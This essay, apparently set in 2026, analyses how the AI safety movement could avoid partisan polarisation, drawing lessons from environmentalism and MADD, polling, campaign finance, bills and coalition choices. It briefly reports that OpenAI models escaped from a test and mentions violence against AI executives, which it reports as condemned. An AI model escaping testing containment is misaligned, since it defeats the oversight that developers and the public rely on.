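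AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* also describes two slower changes that helped make environmentalism partisan. Early campaigns dealt with local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, a burning river in Ohio and dams in the Grand Canyon, and neighbours could work together on these without knowing what their national parties thought. Climate change offered fewer opportunities for local cooperation. Environmental groups also took up liberal positions on unrelated subjects, so fewer people agreed with them about everything.

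*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* calls the report interesting but says its flaws are serious enough to reject it from an academic conference. The comparison with other countries shows that a partisan split was avoidable elsewhere. It is much less certain that American environmentalists could have prevented one, because nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone if they had had more Republican allies.

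Republican leaders were also moving away from environmentalism on their own. George H.W. Bush promised in 1988 to be "the environmental president", but by 1992 he was ridiculing Gore, as Dykstra recalls in *Museum pieces*. That was a year before the BTU tax. Farber likewise thinks conservative environmentalism faded largely because of external political forces. Heninger himself considers fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more to blame than environmentalists, and focuses on environmentalists because other activists can learn from what they did.

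### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In 1980 a drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter, Cari, in California. Lightner founded MADD soon afterwards and travelled the country telling the story. By the end of 1984 MADD had 325 chapters in 47 states, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Lightner, Candy (1946—)*. The cause was easy to spread because drunk drivers killed people everywhere, and a bereaved family could explain the problem to a local reporter or legislator without technical knowledge.

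Few politicians of either party wanted to defend drunk drivers. Reagan appointed Lightner to a national commission on drunk driving in 1984 (Biography.com, *Candy Lightner*). That year he also signed a law that withheld some highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. In 2000 Clinton, a Democrat, signed a law that put similar pressure on states to lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08 per cent.

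MADD had the internal troubles that often follow rapid growth. In October 1985, amid disputes and public questions about its finances, the executive committee asked Lightner to step down as head of the organization. She later complained that MADD had become "far more neo-prohibitionist than I had ever wanted or envisioned", according to InfluenceWatch's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. She said she had started it to deal with drunk driving, but that it had turned against drinking itself.

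That would be message drift, but Lightner was not a neutral judge. By 1994 she worked for a consulting firm that represented restaurants serving alcohol, a job she considered compatible with her earlier work. *The Company She Keeps* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes headlines saying she had switched sides. The line she drew was also less clear than it sounds, because the 1984 law, passed while she was in charge, stopped young adults from buying alcohol whether or not they drove.

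### What differed

| | Environmentalism | Drunk driving | How much campaigners control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry opposition | Fossil fuel companies, allied with Republicans | Alcohol businesses, at least on some proposals | Little |
| Cues from party leaders | Leaders took opposite sides in the 1990s | Presidents of both parties signed laws | Some, by choosing whom to approach |
| Who bears the costs | Everyone who uses energy, especially in regions that produce fuel | Mainly people who drink and drive, and young adults | Some, through the design of bills |
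| Alliances with other causes | Liberal groups and positions | No lasting tie to either party | A lot |
| How clear the harm was | Clear for smog, less so for climate change | A known victim and a known driver | Little |

Industry opposition is not enough to make a cause partisan. The American Beverage Institute, a trade group, fought MADD's proposal to put blood-alcohol readers in private cars, but drunk driving did not become a Republican or a Democratic issue. Environmentalists suffered because their industrial opponents aligned with one party while they themselves were aligning with the other.

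Expanding a group's aims does not always make its cause partisan. If Lightner was right, MADD widened its mission considerably, but disapproval of drinking was not tied to either party. Environmental groups, by contrast, added positions that were already associated with one party.

Campaigners have the most control over their alliances and demands. They have less control over costs, since a law that seriously restricts energy use or AI development will be expensive for somebody. They can't make a future danger as plain as a car crash, but they can describe it honestly and start with harms people have already seen.

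### What Americans think about AI

By the autumn of 2026, majorities in both parties wanted more control over AI. Several polls give results by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980 people in October. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the same month, and *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in mid-September.

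| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Approve of President Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

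The questions and samples differ, so small differences between the gaps mean little. The largest gap is, unsurprisingly, on the question that names Trump. But 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure about his handling of AI, even though 77 per cent approved of him as president. Many of his supporters had apparently not yet taken a cue from him on AI.

Parties agree most on general aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more on which other goals to weigh against that control. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

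Concern about AI seems less likely to become support for restricting it when competition with China is involved. In a September poll for Politico, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Support for the Nuclear Freeze had a similar weakness, since most people wanted a freeze but not one that favoured the Soviets.

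Support for "more regulation" can also mean support for very different laws, from age checks on chatbots to a halt on AI development. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked 1,000 registered voters a question closer to the campaigners' demands, and 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, gives that figure only for voters as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats agree about a ban.

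Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, 42 per cent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 per cent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed Democrats with a significant advantage. In an AP-NORC poll that allowed people to choose neither party, 39 per cent did.

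AI is still a secondary concern for most voters, but it is rising quickly. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who placed it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress grew from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. For inflation, the share was 61 per cent. As AI matters to more voters, politicians have more to gain from claiming the issue for their party.

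### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

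Much of the money went into a contest between Democrats. In a June primary for Congress, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future.

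The networks spent more cautiously after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

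Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. This is weak evidence about AI, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and Republicans did badly for many reasons. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is better evidence because those votes concerned little else. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

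That success could encourage partisan sorting. A party that gains seats by attacking AI companies will probably attack them again, and its opponents may start to defend them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a new Democratic committee that criticized Republicans over AI in close races, had announced $4 million in spending by mid-October. Hashim expects Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

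### Bills, the White House and party leaders

The most ambitious bill comes from the left. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill came a few days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it was not a result of the surge that followed. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a similar ban in October.

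Narrower bills have sponsors in both parties. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Leading the Future later spent $200,000 supporting Moran, which suggests that it did not see every safety bill as a reason to oppose a candidate.

Trump has sent mixed signals. Rothschild describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and says he raged online against "doomers" in September. He also argued that slowing down would help China. But at the end of that month he met the leaders of the big AI companies, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In October his administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models. The commitments are far weaker than a ban, but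 they make it harder for a loyal Republican to dismiss the danger as a Democratic invention.

### Allies and accusations

Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its October walkout, including Food & Water Watch, Voters of Tomorrow, Schools Drop ICE and the feminist group UltraViolet. None is recognizably conservative. The only politicians quoted on the walkout's web page were Sanders and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator. A Republican worried about AI could have agreed with the demand for a freeze and still felt out of place.

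A much broader coalition had already come together in March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed it too. UltraViolet and Public Citizen appear on both lists, so progressive groups were evidently willing to share a cause with religious conservatives. But endorsing a declaration takes much less commitment than bringing supporters onto the streets, and the groups that brought theirs out in October came from one side of politics.

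Some opponents say the campaign is less spontaneous than it looks. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper the *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Wang says they exploited the OpenAI escape, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from 1,300 AI company employees.

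Wang's evidence is mostly connections between people and organizations. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a funder with ties to the movement. The article also notes that Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill on the same day, had both received donations from Anthropic.

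These connections make some coordination likely, and campaigners would be unwise to deny it. But organizing a letter is ordinary advocacy, and past jobs and shared funders are not evidence that the 1,300 signers were insincere. The British abolitionists prepared their 1792 petitions in secret, but the people who signed them still opposed the slave trade. A small network also could not easily have produced the opinions of two-thirds of Republicans. The charge could still do political damage by giving conservatives a reason to distrust the messengers, much as the label "Jacobin" once discredited abolitionists.

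### How far the sorting has gone

Politicians and activists have begun to divide by party over AI, but voters have not divided much. The partisan gaps of 13 to 22 points on regulation and pace are similar to the gap over the environment in 1997, and well short of the 50 points that gap later reached. The comparison is rough, partly because an earlier gap of about 10 points over the environment, in the 1970s, later closed. Since the AI polls asked different questions at nearly the same time, they cannot show whether the parties are moving apart.

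The environmental split also opened while leaders and organizations were taking sides, so the walkout's partners and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill are a more worrying sign than the polls. But Republicans have sponsored safety bills, both campaign networks still fund candidates from both parties, and Congress has not yet passed a federal AI law. A recorded vote on a real slowdown, with its downsides spelled out, would be a much harder test of bipartisan support than any of these surveys.

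## What AI safety leaders can and cannot control

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously think campaigners should not seek mass support. Anton Leicht made the fullest case for this view in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

### Whether to seek a crowd

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects other causes to capture a popular AI safety movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so a group that wants many supporters will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment or tech companies. It will then struggle to hold those supporters to the original aim, because nobody can see the risk of extinction going down, and they may turn to issues where they can see progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and keep the same aim because they can count deaths.

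Leicht also expects a movement to discredit people who are already effective. Most of the public knows little about AI safety, so the most visible protesters will shape the reputation of the whole field, including its experts. An organized crowd can also make genuine public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks they did so partly because the conservative opposition, led by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, was plainly genuine. He would prefer several narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, like the youth organization Encode.

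Social Change Lab and PauseAI reply that politicians rarely act without a constituency behind them. The gains from years of quiet work by experts proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act, as Transformer reports. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the result.

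Events since then support parts of both arguments. Conservative writers did call the protests fake, as Leicht predicted, including Eastman in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). But Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked the experts, including METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for companies. METR could not have avoided this by keeping away from protesters. Narrow groups are not safe from attack either, since the *Stanford Review* article that alleged a plot by effective altruists cited Encode's support for the AI employees' open letter.

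Attention can also come without a movement seeking it. Coxon reached 100 million people without a movement, and within a month *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) predicted a backlash across much of the Western world. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

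If AI safety suddenly gains mass attention, people will look for a group to join whether or not anyone has tried to build a movement. Leaders can still decide what those people find when they arrive, and Leicht's essay is a useful list of what could go wrong.

### Fixing the demand

PauseAI put its demand in its name. Its British branch sees this as a safeguard against adopting a softer message, which would often be more popular in the short run.

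Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, which people would join by endorsing a set statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and that this is an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by talking to their families at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians or ringing bells across a city at 8 p.m. They could also propose new ways to spread the message and vote on them. Grace expects the fixed statement to limit message drift and make it easier to police, though in November 2026 she had not settled its wording.

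The earlier cases suggest that putting a demand in fixed wording protects it from newcomers better than from politicians. The slave trade committee kept the same demand for twenty years, partly because petition signers could not vote on it. The Freeze also had its demand in its name, but Congress kept the word "freeze" and let the two governments "decide when and how" it would start. Congress could easily do the same with "pause".

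Leicht objects that a movement cannot keep changing its demands, while good AI policy has to change as the technology does. For example, an open letter in March 2023 asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but companies have long since built such systems. A 2025 statement, reprinted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has aged better because it names no model. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. But somebody would still have to decide when scientists had reached that consensus.

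A group could keep its short public demand and publish a separate list of minimum terms, which it updates as the technology changes. For PauseAI, the list might say that a pause must have a start date, outside inspectors and no exemption for models that companies use only internally, because a company that keeps its strongest model to itself can look as if it has paused. If a senator then offered a pause to begin "when conditions permit", volunteers could see the same afternoon that the offer lacked the required start date. The Freeze had no such list when the House began amending the freeze resolution.

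There is fairly strong evidence that these rules keep newcomers from rewriting a demand, but much weaker evidence that keeping a demand fixed helps a movement win. The abolitionists kept theirs fixed and lost several times before they won.

### One cause or several

The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people start to wonder whether she really believes in the asteroid.

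The essay objects to what it calls "hobby politics", such as a safety leader's opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It does not ask campaigners to stay out of politics altogether, which would be impossible for anyone who wants governments to regulate chips and sign treaties. It proposes that organizations take positions only on AI, that people say less about their other causes the more public their role is, and that campaigners actively look for champions on both left and right.

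In its attack on METR, for example, Foundation for Freedom Online pointed out that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, an opinion unrelated to testing AI models but likely to put off conservative readers. Silence about open borders would not have prevented the attack, since the group also objected to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, but it would have given the group less material.

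It is harder to decide which coalitions to build. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains the danger to general audiences, therefore wants campaigners to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. McCoy doubts that talk of extinction will bring even hundreds of people to a protest.

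Two recent protests make that look too pessimistic. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI on 21 November 2026. At PauseAI UK's earlier rate of growth, about 750 would have been expected by December. Two weeks later, a march organized by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug drew hundreds. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, and listed harms from misinformation to copyright theft but did not mention extinction. These are rough counts from one small outlet, but the longer list of causes evidently did not guarantee a bigger crowd.

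Groups can work together on one demand without adopting each other's programmes. The slave trade committee did this when it accepted a Jamaican estate owner's support, as did PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug when they marched together in February. American environmental groups, by contrast, took up liberal positions on unrelated subjects.

A petition can also combine demands that its supporters don't all share. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks for a temporary pause, stronger data protection, and AI that serves the common good "rather than for investor profit". Someone who wants the pause but has nothing against investors cannot sign for the pause alone.

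The choice of allies also matters. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which organizes protests against Trump. Churches have members from both parties. A stall at a No Kings march would probably collect more signatures, but it would also make Republicans think the cause belonged to their opponents.

One reader commented on the second-cause essay that AI safety people had already lost a lot by avoiding the left. The reader argued that left-wing allies would have made them warier of commercial motives, and that fewer of them might have gone to work for AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so rejects the premise that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. That is true of some left-wing critics but not of Bernie Sanders. Campaigners who refuse all mixed coalitions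 may lose most of the large organizations willing to march with them.

An organization loses little by keeping quiet about unrelated causes, so modest evidence is enough to recommend it. The case against broad coalitions is weaker because it relies heavily on what happened to environmentalism in one country.

### Who may use the name

Anyone can join PauseAI by filling in a form, and the organization tells supporters to welcome people who disagree with them on other issues. To represent it as a volunteer, a member must join a team and sign an agreement, and can then have a PauseAI email address, according to PauseAI. Like several other groups, it does not let members do anything illegal.

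The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 showed the limits of these rules. The man police arrested for it had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public Discord server, where nobody has to sign an agreement to post. PauseAI unequivocally condemned the attack, but a group with an open chat server can't vet everyone who posts there, and many readers will not distinguish a poster from a volunteer.

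A group has much more control over its spokespeople. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. The center could act quickly because Sherman had a job there. Extinction Rebellion had no comparable control over the protesters who climbed onto trains at Canning Town, even after most of its supporters had objected.

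A group should therefore be able to withdraw the right to use its name, and should say in advance who decides. This is harder when separate organizations share a name. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders, but a reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* pointed out that the public will judge them together despite any disclaimers. A written agreement on when either would lose the right to use the name would be more useful than another disclaimer.

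In SDS and the German Pirate Party, whoever turned up could change the national programme. A group could instead let newcomers run local campaigns immediately but make them wait six months before voting on the central demand. The wait should not be much longer, because it would also stop newcomers from voting to correct the founders' mistakes.

A ban on lawbreaking is more debatable than a ban on violence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks made home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Michaël Trazzi found a small, brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and later went on hunger strike. Organized protest may also give angry people an alternative to violence, in which case expelling them could be risky.

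People who want to break the law peacefully can do so under another name, as the founders of Stop AI did. Leicht doubts that this protects the moderates, because the public will not tell the groups apart, especially if they share funders. The press did question PauseAI and Stop AI together after the attack in April.

Canning Town is strong evidence that a group needs the power to withdraw its name from an action. Experiments on radical protest also support disowning violence immediately. They do not clearly show whether to disown peaceful lawbreaking, because researchers found only small benefits to moderate groups, and sometimes none.

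### Preparing for the first week

According to PauseAI, the volunteers who welcome new members commit to two to five hours a week for at least three months, hold a welcome call every fortnight and sometimes talk to new members individually. If an individual call takes half an hour, a volunteer with five hours a week can speak to ten people. PauseAI gets 200 applicants a month, or about 46 a week, so it would need about five such volunteers to call them all. If applications rose to 2,000 a month, it would need about 46 volunteers, or 115 if each had only two hours a week.

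It could not find that many people in a week, but it could hold a group call every evening instead of every two weeks and save individual calls for people who offer to lead something. It could also give newcomers a choice of tasks. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", and some of them would presumably rather write to a politician or welcome the next newcomers.

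PauseAI UK has outlined its response to an AI catastrophe that did not threaten humanity's survival. It would announce a protest immediately, contact every major newspaper about a global pause agreement, and demonstrate outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. The first two steps are easy to prepare. Daily demonstrations would take up experienced volunteers' time just when new volunteers were waiting to hear from them, so a weekly protest might be wiser.

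The companies are preparing too. According to Herbst, executives doubt that regulation can pass now, but they are trying to educate members of Congress so that the companies can influence the rules that follow a disaster. Campaigners who want legislators to consider their proposed text will need to draft it and give it to sponsors before then.

Publicity is easier to get at short notice than trained organizers. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A group that can buy an audience within weeks should probably spend its money on training people before a surge. PauseAI has begun to do this, and about 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first training conference in June 2025.

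It has had little money, however. Fournes, its chief executive, reported a donation that would keep it going for two more months, and a plan to rely on volunteers if the money ran out. Every group should have a plan like that. Extinction Rebellion had to stop paying its activists within months of its most successful appeal. A group that receives a lot of money during a surge could hire on short contracts until it learns how many donors give again.

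Most groups never have a surge, and money held back for one could have paid for lobbying. This is a serious objection to large reserves but a weaker one to a welcome team, because PauseAI was already getting more newcomers than it could handle. The older cases give good reason to think that groups lose people by making them wait, but nobody has measured how many a prepared group would keep.

### Friends in more than one party

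PauseAI US deliberately keeps its messaging bipartisan. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, began his career in environmental policy and told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid climate change's fate "at all costs". PauseAI UK says it stays non-partisan by using neutral language and sticking to one issue.

AI safety leaders can adopt neutral language more easily than they can recruit sponsors from several parties. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* names four Republicans, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis, who have expressed serious worries about AI. Campaigners could approach such politicians before a bill has a Democratic author and give them a real share in writing it. They could also refuse to hold a rally until politicians from both parties have agreed to speak.

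The Freeze did much of this and had Republican sponsors from the day its resolution reached Congress, but by 1984 its prospects still depended on a Democrat beating Reagan. MADD kept support in both parties, but it had an easier cause. Sponsors from several parties seem to help, but they don't guarantee anything. This inference is only moderately strong because parties may also be more willing to sponsor causes that were unlikely to divide them anyway.

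### Would half the public be enough?

Some campaigners think it is futile to try to avoid polarization, because almost every important issue in America ends up dividing the parties and opponents will make sure AI does too. *The current AI strategic landscape* says a left-right split is almost inevitable but would cause a lot of trouble. Others would welcome a split because most people already agree with the campaigners but few politicians make AI a priority, and a party that adopted the cause would have a reason to fight for it.

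A partisan split is not inevitable, since France and South Korea largely avoided one over the environment. Even in America, a split need not be total. Gun control has divided the parties for decades, yet both Republicans and Democrats widely support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

Whether half the public is better than none depends on what campaigners want. Some of their aims need only one party's votes:

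| Aim | Votes needed | Could one party do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law in an American state | A majority of legislators and, normally, the governor's signature | Yes, in many states |
| British law | A majority in the House of Commons, in practice | Yes |
| Federal law that the president vetoes | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress | Almost never |
| Treaty that the United States ratifies | Two-thirds of the Senate | Almost never |

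PauseAI wants an international treaty, so support from half the American public would probably not be enough. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. A president could sign a looser agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. A pause that ended when a new president took office would be little use against a danger that lasts longer than one presidency.

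People who expect superintelligence within two or three years can reasonably answer that a law one party passes quickly may be better than a bipartisan treaty that comes too late. But in Washington that party would have to be the president's, and he is a Republican until 2029. Campaigners in a hurry therefore have even more reason to look for Republican allies.

A group that mainly wants a state law can accept polarization more readily, though polarization may make a later treaty harder for everyone else. If the parties do split over the issue, campaigners can still try to keep a few dissenters in each.

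### What leaders cannot control

Campaigners can brief politicians and choose which ones to appear with, but they cannot control what party leaders decide. Trump could make opposition to "doomers" a test of loyalty, or he could build on the voluntary commitments he obtained from AI companies in September. Democrats could turn anger at those companies into an election slogan without consulting any safety group. The Freeze's leaders similarly could not stop Mondale from endorsing them or Reagan from borrowing their language.

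AI safety leaders cannot control how opponents describe their campaign. Foundation for Freedom Online, for example, compares AI safety experts to the people who, in its view, built a censorship industry on social media. Leicht reports that administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes. A group can, however, publish its own funders and partners so that nobody can claim to have uncovered them.

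Lone attackers may have little or no connection to any organization. Within 48 hours of the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two other people over a shooting there. The two reportedly had no link to the man arrested for the attack. Much of the online applause came from people outside the AI safety world. Leaders can report threats, avoid language that seems to permit violence and prepare a condemnation, but these steps won't stop someone they don't know.

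Outside events can undo good preparation. War with France silenced the abolitionists, and a pandemic kept Extinction Rebellion off the streets. An AI disaster might bring campaigners more supporters than they could recruit on their own. It might also persuade governments that only the most powerful AI can defend against the next attack, and lead them to build it faster.
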